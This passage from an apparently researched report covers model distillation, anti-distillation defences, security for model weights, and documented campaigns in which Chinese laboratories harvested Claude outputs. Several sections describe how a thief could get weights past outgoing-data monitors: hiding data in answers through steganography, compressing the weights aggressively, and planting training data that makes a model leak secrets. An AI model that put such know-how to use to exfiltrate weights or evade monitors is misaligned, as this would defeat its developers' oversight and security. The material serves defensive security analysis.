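| 1 million (OpenThoughts2) | – | 60.7% |
| 1.2 million (OpenThoughts3) | – | 69.0% |

Only the large differences are worth interpreting, because the figures come from different groups with different testing methods, and DeepSeek's 7B student started from a version of Qwen2.5 that specialises in mathematics. The most striking difference is in the 17,000-example row, where the same data raised the 32B student's score to 63.3% but did not improve the 7B student's. The smaller model needed about a million examples to reach a similar score.

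The quality of the examples matters as well as their number. OpenThoughts3 has only a fifth more examples than OpenThoughts2, yet the 7B student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 38.7% to 53.3%. But scores also rose with quantity when Guha and colleagues increased the number of examples from 316 to 31,600 without changing how they chose them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) mentions a later version of the s1 data with answers from R1 instead of Gemini. When Guha and colleagues trained the 7B model on that set and on LIMO's, it scored lower with each than with their own data.

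A student can also learn to reason without a teacher, and how much a teacher helps varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning alone in two cases. DeepSeek's distilled student averaged 71.55 across several tests, while the student without a teacher averaged 58.45. For a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, the averages were 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with reinforcement learning alone, a difference of less than two points.

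Newer work tests *agents*, models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares small models on seven sets of such tasks, including fixing software bugs. DeepSeek's 7B student averaged 0.5% and the 1.2-million-example student 0.6%, while an 8B model that Nvidia trained for command-line work averaged 26.0%. A million examples of mathematics, science and short programs taught the students almost nothing about agent work. A distiller who wants several capabilities therefore has to collect examples of each, which raises the total number needed.

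### Queries behind the examples

A distiller has to ask more questions than the number of training examples suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini 59,029 questions and kept only 1,000 of the answers. In Libon and colleagues' terms, the data budget and the query budget were both 59,029. A student trained on 1,000 randomly chosen answers scored 36.7% on a 30-problem test, compared with 50.0% for the student trained on the 1,000 they had kept. The margin of error is wide with so few problems, but the random selection also did worse on a set of 500 mathematics problems.

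The experiment could have used fewer Gemini queries. One of its filters removed questions that two Qwen models could already answer, and this filter could have been run before querying Gemini. The minimum number of queries needed for this result is probably between 1,000 and 59,029.

Training on all of the answers gave 53.3%, which is indistinguishable on this test from the 50.0% achieved with the selected answers, and took 394 H100-hours instead of 7. Selection therefore reduced the computing needed for training but not the number of queries. Even 394 H100-hours is less than a day on 17 H100s, so computing power is hardly an obstacle to this kind of distillation.

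OpenThoughts3 gets more examples from each question. Guha and colleagues sampled 16 answers to every question, so 1.2 million examples need only about 75,000 questions. Choosing good questions was still a large part of the work, since they filtered three million mathematics questions to find the best ones. According to natolambert, finding prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a data set.

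### Teaching an ability or bringing it out

Researchers in 2023 had good reason to think that imitation was mostly superficial. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, describes two of the best-known attempts, Alpaca and Vicuna. Stanford made Alpaca by training Meta's 7B LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Vicuna was trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and its developers estimated that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande and colleagues tested models of this type in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters liked the answers, but the student models had gained little on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, except on tasks that their training examples covered. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model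 than from more imitation.

Base models have since become much better. Ye and colleagues point out that Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. Newer teachers included reasoning models such as R1 and Gemini Flash Thinking, which showed users long step-by-step working, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 gave only a fairly short answer.

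Both groups that used small samples think their examples taught the student hardly any mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already learned to reason from its original training data and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. The alternative explanation is that 1,000 worked solutions contain enough information to teach a new skill.

Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples. The older model has as many weights as the 32B Qwen2.5 but was originally trained on less and lower-quality mathematics. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. If the examples had contained the skill, both models should have learned much of it.

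Errors in the training data support the same explanation. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the answers in the s1 set correct, and Guha and colleagues found that removing doubtful answers didn't help their students. Wrong answers in nearly half the examples should harm a student that was learning mathematics from them, but might not harm one that was learning to work slowly and check each step. The LIMO student also improved in subjects and languages outside its training data. Its score on the mathematics in a Chinese graduate school entrance exam rose from 48.2% to 73.4%, though none of its training problems was in Chinese.

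DeepSeek's own work provides further support, because it brought out similar abilities without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a much larger model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. A thousand examples from a teacher are therefore a shortcut to an ability that a good base model could develop by itself with much more training.

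If the untrained model already had the full ability, its most common answer over many attempts might show it. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with up to 64 answers per problem, and the untrained model still did worse than the trained student. This is some evidence against the simplest version of this view, but taking the most common answer could miss an ability that the model rarely uses.

Memorization is another possible explanation. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, months after the 2024 AIME, so the model may have seen some of the problems or solutions. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after the release. The 7B student's score on it rose from 8.0% to 53.3% after training on 1.2 million examples, so memorization can't explain most of that gain. But the result doesn't establish that a thousand examples would work as well on new problems.

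The 7B students look more like cases of teaching. They gained nothing from 17,000 examples but improved steadily with more. They reasoned better without gaining knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge in many subjects, the student trained on 1.2 million examples scored 10.2%, while the model without that training scored 12.7%.

Overall, the evidence favours activation for strong base models on competition mathematics. A provider loses less to a rival whose student needs only a thousand examples, because that rival already has most of the capability and could probably get the rest by reinforcement learning. If the rival's model lacks the capability, the teacher's answers are worth much more, but the rival also needs many more of them.

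### When distillation beats ordinary training

A distiller could also use a teacher from the start, instead of fine-tuning a model that somebody else has trained. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this at Apple with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights and up to 512 billion tokens of data. Their students matched the teacher's full probabilities. They fitted the student's prediction error L_S with the formula

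L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's error, L̃_S is the error that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data, N_S is the student's number of weights and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. The remaining letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more data, and with unlimited amounts of both, the student's error approaches the teacher's. The formula predicts the measured errors to within about 1%.

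According to this law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's computing or data stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If the developer has to train a teacher just for one student, it would do better to train the student directly.

Someone who distils a competitor's model already meets the second condition, because the competitor has paid for the teacher. Under the first condition, distillation helps most when the distiller is short of data or computing power. It is therefore more useful for catching up than for taking the lead, which fits Epoch AI's guess that it narrows the gap between laboratories without closing it.

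Running the teacher also takes computing. Training the student on one token takes about three times as much computing as running the student on it, so the teacher uses more computing per token than the student's training does if it has more than three times as many weights. A teacher a hundred times the student's size uses about 33 times as much. An API customer pays for the teacher's computing through the price of each answer.

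A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because its probabilities become harder for a weak student to imitate as the teacher improves. This is called the *capacity gap*. Guha and colleagues found something similar with text, where QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 although R1 scored higher on several of the tests they used. The capacity gap may be the reason, but it could also have helped that QwQ and the student both come from the Qwen family. In either case, the best teacher for a given student may be an open-weight model whose developer puts no limit on queries.

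The Apple experiments used ordinary English web text and models far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact thresholds may not apply in other settings, but the results give a sense of scale. The researchers trained their standard models on about 20 tokens per weight, or 155 billion tokens for a model with 7.75 billion weights. A distiller buying that much text from an API would need 31 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, about twice the number of exchanges that Anthropic reported in 2026.

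The minimum useful quantity for distillation therefore runs from about a thousand examples to tens of millions. About a thousand can be enough when the base model is strong, it already handles the subject well, and the distiller accepts a score of 50–57% on a test where DeepSeek's 800,000 examples produced 72.6%. Smaller students and unfamiliar tasks need hundreds of thousands or more. For a fixed capability, the number should fall as open-weight base models improve, just as the number of chips does. Perhaps no rival has a base model good enough to learn the leading models' newest capabilities from a thousand examples.

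Current practice is closer to the high end. natolambert estimates that typical fine-tuning sets contain about a million prompts, and considers them only the start of a long process of further filtering and reinforcement learning. In natolambert's view, distillation from closed models is most useful for entering a field where American laboratories are far ahead, such as research-level physics. natolambert also thinks it contributes less to the final model than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. This is one practitioner's judgement, and laboratories seldom publish enough for outsiders to check it.

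### Defences and the attacker they assume

A provider can limit who sends queries and how many they send, or it can change the answers so that a student model learns less from them. Changing the answers is appealing because it might work even when the distiller looks like an ordinary customer. Researchers disagree about how well it works, largely because they test it against different attackers.

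Libon and colleagues propose that every test of a defence should specify a query budget, a data budget and an *interface profile*. The interface profile describes what the API lets a customer send, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what the customer gets back. It would include whether customers receive token probabilities and the model's full reasoning. OpenAI, for instance, gives customers a summary of its models' reasoning rather than the full text, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 4. The framework doesn't count anything the attacker does on its own computers towards the budgets, since the provider can't control it.

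The case study is *antidistillation sampling*. As the teacher model generates text, the method uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which tokens would most harm a student trained on them, then makes those tokens more likely. A single setting controls the strength, and raising it harms students more but also makes the teacher's answers worse for everyone.

The test used 5,231 school mathematics questions, with a 7B model as the teacher and a 3B Llama model as the student. In the original evaluation, the method lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Li and colleagues report almost the same trade-off, with drops of 37.88% and 19.03%. Few companies would accept losing a fifth of their product's accuracy, so the defence looks hard to justify even if it works as reported.

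The defence also looks much weaker against a more capable attacker. The original evaluation assumed an attacker who asks each question once and trains on the answers. Libon and colleagues varied the query budget and one feature of the interface, and under some of those assumptions the student lost only a few per cent. They conclude that the 40% figure depends as much on the assumed attacker as on the defence. Their experiments cover one method and a small set of models, but the measured strength of any defence that changes answers depends on the attacker assumed. A provider that relied on the original figure could wrongly believe its model was safe.

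Li and colleagues try to avoid harming the teacher's performance by letting it finish its answer before their method rewrites the reasoning. The rewrite merges steps and leaves out connections but keeps the final answer unchanged. They report that this reduces what students learn more than earlier methods did, with no loss of accuracy for the teacher. However, they test it as the earlier papers did, so the objection from Libon and colleagues applies here too. A customer who wants to understand or check the reasoning also gets a deliberately opaque version of it.

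Jiang compared nine settings of simpler defences under the same conditions. The teacher was the 14B Qwen3 with its long reasoning mode switched off, the student was the 7B Qwen2.5, and the training set had 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. The table gives the strongest version of each defence. The last column shows the average fall in the teacher's own scores, which is how much worse the defence makes the model for honest customers.

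| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Cost to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |

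Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Wrong answers hardly affected the student's performance in mathematics, as the s1 and OpenThoughts results would suggest.

These results are weaker evidence against the other defences than they seem, because Jiang's undefended student may have learned no mathematics from the teacher. It scored 67.8% on 500 mathematics problems, while Guha and colleagues measured the same 7B model at 70.8% on the same problems without any distillation. If the student learned nothing, paraphrasing and false answers had no gain to remove. A fairer test would use a teacher that clearly improves the student.

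Removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd, because the defence in Jiang's set-up strips the working after the teacher has finished, so the final answer should be as accurate as before. The filter may also have lost or damaged many of the answers. If it did, a provider that hid the reasoning without damaging the answers would lose much less accuracy, but the student's drop to 31.4% would also be partly due to damaged training data.

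Hiding the model's reasoning is still the most plausible of these defences for mathematics, because the successful small-sample experiments all relied on long worked solutions. Its value depends on whether a distiller can find comparable reasoning elsewhere, and R1 and QwQ-32B provide theirs openly. It protects programming ability much less, because the code a customer pays for is itself the worked solution.

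## Measurements and expert judgements on stolen weights and methods

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief could copy it out of a data centre in a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or in about 12 days at one megabyte a second. The thief needs only one copy, but because that copy is so large, a company can guard its weights partly by measuring how much data leaves the data centre.

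Counting outgoing bytes does very little to protect training methods, because people can remember them and take them elsewhere. The evidence on methods is therefore mostly the judgement of security experts, while the evidence on weights includes technical measurements.

### Limits on outgoing data

A company can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. An attacker who has broken into those machines then needs days or weeks to get the file out, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and said it expected to lower them until a thief would struggle to remove the weights undetected. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI restricts outgoing traffic by default when models run, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* also lists such controls among its safeguards. Neither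 company gives the size of its limits in these documents, so outsiders can't tell whether a thief would need minutes or months.

A company that serves the public can't set the cap below its customers' traffic. Suppose ten million customers each receive 10,000 tokens a day, at about four bytes a token. That comes to 400 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of that capacity could copy out the example model in two and a half days. Images and video would make the traffic much larger.

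The thief could hide data inside answers that look normal, which is called steganography. If two words would work equally well in a sentence, the choice between them can carry one bit. Sending pieces of the file instead of answers wouldn't work, because customers would complain and simple filters would catch it.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a defence against a thief who hides stolen weights in a model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed should produce the same answer. A separate, trusted server can rerun the model with that seed and flag any token that an honest server would have been very unlikely to choose. Checking a finished answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can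 process all the tokens at once. The match is never perfect, since chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which leaves the thief a little room to hide data.

Researchers tested the method on models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. On the largest, it limited an undetected thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. By then the theft might hardly be worth it, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about half a year in cyber capabilities. A thief who wanted a hacking tool could wait about as long and download one.

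These figures apply only to a thief who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who controlled 10,000 servers could send out a ten-thousandth of the file from each and finish before anyone responded to the alarm. The rate of false alarms is also unclear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The difference would matter a great deal to a provider that sends out billions of tokens a day.

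Compression weakens all limits of this kind. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief could shrink a model much further than its owner normally would, because the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with some extra training. They measured performance after repair only for small models, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones, though they found signs that large models compress better.

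In their simple model of detection, the company has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a 200-day theft succeeds 13% of the time. If the file were a tenth of the size, the theft would take 20 days and succeed 82% of the time. A company that sets its limit according to the full size of its model therefore overestimates its safety.

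Brown and colleagues favour hiding a watermark in the weights so the owner could recognise a stolen copy. Watermarking is cheap and could deter a company that planned to sell access to the model. It would be much less effective against a government that ran the model in secret, and it can't recover the copy.

Network limits don't stop an employee who can carry out a disk. Anthropic says that any employee who needs access to its weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission is temporary.

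### Five levels of security for weights

Many discussions of weight security use a framework from RAND's 2024 study. The study listed 38 attack vectors, distinct techniques that could contribute to a theft, such as stealing a password, bribing an employee or tampering with equipment before delivery. A real operation would usually combine several. The study also defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker.

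| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate effort | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
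| 5 | Their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

Hackers can pay between $10,000 and $2.5 million to learn of a flaw that the software's maker hasn't discovered, according to the 2024 study. A level 3 attacker's budget would cover some of these flaws, while a level 5 attacker's would cover hundreds.

The definitions are weaker than they may seem. A level 4 system can "likely" stop "most" standard operations by the leading cyber powers, each of which can run more than 100 a year. If such a system stops 95% of them and one state makes 20 independent attempts on the same company, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For level 5, RAND claims only that the system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

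No public standard explained how to build a level 5 system until 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from leading AI companies. Version 0.1, dated March 2026 and released in May, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The group wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

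The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller enclaves, each at a single site. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate of outgoing data, so the cap should hold even if an attacker controls all the software inside. This works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave. To reduce that data, operators could strip out the model's reasoning before releasing its answers, or do more of the work inside the enclave.

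The standard would be difficult to meet and to work under. It bars direct network links between enclaves, so staff would have to move large files between sites on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Today's AI chips also lack some of the protection the standard requires. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to help keep their memory private. It is also uncertain whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

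The standard is mainly for companies approaching fully automated AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a model at that stage to be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. That may be right, but the network has no public-facing part, so it can't protect a model while customers are using it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a separate level 5 design for running models, which uses hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Both are designs, and researchers will have to build and attack them to get evidence that they would stop a determined state.

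### What developers claim

Developers claim far less than level 5. Anthropic's 2025 protections are meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. They exclude states that specifically target the company and insiders who can get access to systems that handle the weights. The company reported more than 100 new controls and said 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks.

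The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3. Anthropic's exclusions fit that estimate fairly well, except that level 3 is also meant to stop insiders such as senior researchers. Since US export rules no longer single out weights, a foreign government's access to them depends almost entirely on how well the companies protect them.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that "corporate espionage teams" must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Many AI companies run their models on machines owned by cloud providers, whose staff may have physical access to them. Anthropic says it requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by several people. Public documents aren't enough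 to determine whether those controls would stop the partner itself.

Access to a running model is also easier to get than its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They could presumably send the model requests, but this did not give them a copy of the weights to keep after Anthropic cut them off.

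### Why methods leak through people

A half-hour phone call contains about 4,500 words, or 27 kilobytes of text, which would take less than a thirtieth of a second to send at one megabyte a second. The example model is 37 million times larger. Even 50,000 lines of code come to only a couple of megabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that weights are unusually easy to defend because nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on by word of mouth.

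In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to training methods and other algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by written worksheet, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts judged whether each kind of attacker could use each technique, and whether each set of defences would stop it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and looked for cases where attackers scored higher than the defences.

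They ended up with 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 came from the 2024 study and six were new:

- getting an employee to reveal something in conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- planting training data that makes a model collect or reveal secrets.

Five of the six involve people talking, moving to another job or working where others can see or hear them. The experts at the workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, the use of people to obtain secrets, as the most serious threat. Some of this happens without a spy, when employees give away secrets by accident at conferences and parties. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. An internal AI assistant with access to a company's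 code might also reveal a secret to an employee not supposed to know it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend *compartmentalisation*, or dividing secrets among separate groups so that no single person or machine holds all of them. At level 2, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment, and level 4 separates the compartments with encryption. A spy who got a job at the company would then learn about only one area. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

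The restrictions on daily life also grow. Level 4 sets strict rules on foreign travel, requires reports on personal relationships, and allows remote work only from approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods and may require staff to live on site.

These rules could seriously damage research, because much of it involves combining ideas from different areas. A researcher who improves the training data may need to know how colleagues have changed the model's design. Strict secrecy could then slow the leader as well as its rivals, and so reduce the lead it was supposed to protect. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection was expensive and that a capable state would be hard to stop without it, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense.

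A survey of this kind is good at finding gaps in a company's defences. When specialists from several fields agree that an amateur could exploit a gap, the company should probably fix it. But the scores are not probabilities. If 18 of 20 experts say an attack is feasible, that does not mean it works 90% of the time, or show how often anybody tries it.

The choice of experts matters too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four specialists in security engineering, three in human intelligence and one in AI research. The security specialists can judge how someone might steal a method, but AI researchers can better judge how much a rival could do with a half-understood idea. Professional background also seems to have influenced some answers. Experts from traditional cybersecurity questioned expensive physical defences such as soundproofed and shielded rooms, while those from intelligence agencies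 mostly considered them essential against states. Either group could be right, since the intelligence experts may know of attacks the others have never seen, or may be too used to government budgets.

### Known leaks and prosecutions

The best-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in, after Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Limits on outgoing data could not have prevented the leak, because Meta was sending out the files on purpose. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded and shared them.

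The case of Google software engineer Linwei Ding involved stolen know-how. According to US prosecutors, he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and took more than a thousand. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. He copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDF files, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he was setting up an AI company in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

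The two cases fit the distinction between weights and methods. Anyone with a suitable computer could run LLaMA, while Ding's files would have been useful mainly to a company that could build large computing systems. Ding's case also supports the experts' emphasis on insiders. However, prosecutors can charge only people who get caught, and an employee who remembers a method and describes it to a new employer leaves much less evidence than one who uploads a thousand files.

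A third case is still before the courts. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, as summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, OpenAI staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room where people regularly discussed confidential research and product plans. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

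The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) gives the trial date as 20 January. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that the defence said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was over. The case is therefore not yet evidence of a leaked method, but it does show that someone can get a thumb-sized recorder into a room where executives discuss research.

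### Chips to run a stolen model

A thief needs at least 13 H100s to load the example model, and would probably use 16, in two standard servers of eight. Using 16 leaves 280 gigabytes of memory for the conversations in progress. At an illustrative but plausible rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the cluster costs $40 an hour, or about $350,000 a year. Many criminal groups could afford that. They would also escape the developer's monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic gives this as a main reason to protect weights.

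The number of chips needed for wider use depends on how much text the model must produce. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one uses 50 billion weights per token, with two arithmetic operations for each weight, a token takes 10¹¹ operations. An H100 running at 5% of its top rated speed would produce about 1,000 tokens a second in total across many users.

| Use of the stolen model | Tokens per second | H100s |
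|---|---|---|
| One copy for a small group | Up to 16,000 | 16 |
| 10 million users, 10,000 tokens a day each | 1.2 million | About 1,200 |
| 100,000 agents, 50 tokens a second each, all day | 5 million | 5,000 |
| 1 million such agents | 50 million | 50,000 |

The larger figures are probably too low. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply very roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents for a billion users, or 7,500 for ten million, which is six times the figure in the table. Real services need spare capacity for busy hours, produce images as well as text, and use computing power to read long documents. Agents also tend to read much more than they write.

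Even so, the difference between the first row and the last is large enough to survive errors of this size.

### Inference scaling and the value of stolen weights

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights could become less valuable if more of a model's ability comes from computing at the time of use. Developers once improved their models mainly by spending more on training, and a thief got the benefit of that spending for free. Developers now also get better results by letting a model think for longer or make many attempts at each problem, and a thief has to pay for that computing every time it uses the model. The weights of open-weight models would lose value for the same reason.

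Running the example model at 16,000 tokens a second, the 16-chip cluster could do 58 jobs an hour if each took a million tokens. If each took a billion, one job would take about 17 hours and a thousand would take two years, which would be far too slow for a thief who wanted to replace a large workforce.

But a billion-token job would cost only about $700 in rent. A criminal group that needed one working attack on a bank would pay that if the model could split the work into many parallel attempts. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger for broad economic use than for a few valuable crimes.

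Ord points out that it also depends on where developers use the extra computing. They can use long reasoning during training, then train the model to reach the same answers more quickly. The benefit of that computing ends up in the weights, so a thief again gets it without having to do the computing. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way.

A thief could even do some of this on its own hardware. With the weights, it can see the teacher's full reasoning and exact token probabilities, and no provider can limit its queries. At full speed, the 16 chips could generate a million 5,000-token answers in under four days, and the thief could train a smaller model on them. That model would probably be worse, but it would need fewer chips per user.

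Unlike criminals, states may already have the chips to run stolen weights. Epoch AI estimates that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, enough to run about 13 million agents on the assumptions in the table, and more than a million even if those assumptions are ten times too generous. A government with that many chips could still use stolen weights, though inference scaling would make them more expensive to run. If automated research becomes the most valuable use of a model, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, thieves that already have large data centres will have the most to gain.

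## Observed campaigns to train on rivals' model outputs

A distiller can collect a model's answers through an ordinary account, without breaking into anything. However, Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers has to hide its identity. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, often through proxy services that resell access, to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

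| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for use in reinforcement learning, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it wanted the newest abilities as well as cheap text. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and similar traces, some of which led to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It describes these methods only in outline, so outsiders can't check the attributions or the number of exchanges.

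OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of getting OpenAI's models to reveal reasoning that the API normally hides, as Nathan Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios also wrote a memo about coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

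### Later and larger counts

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, reports Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
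|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Adding the February figures brings the total to at least 206 million exchanges. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the later one, so the two can't be added together.

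SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from a Washington think tank, gives the June figure as 28.8 million exchanges over the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June, or 640,000 a day. Even if all of those exchanges took place in May or later, at least 122 million more followed by the end of July, at about 2.2 million a day. Either the campaign more than tripled its daily volume after Anthropic had found it, or Anthropic later traced older traffic to Alibaba that it had missed the first time, and either would be a problem for a provider that relies on detection.

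An exchange isn't the same as a training example, though. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers Claude's answers. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest only served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its research software. An agent typically sends a new request after every step of a task, so one worked example may take dozens of exchanges. If the average task took 50 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million would amount to about three million examples. That is still more than twice the 1.2 million examples in the largest training set used in the laboratory experiments.

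### The American agencies' advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

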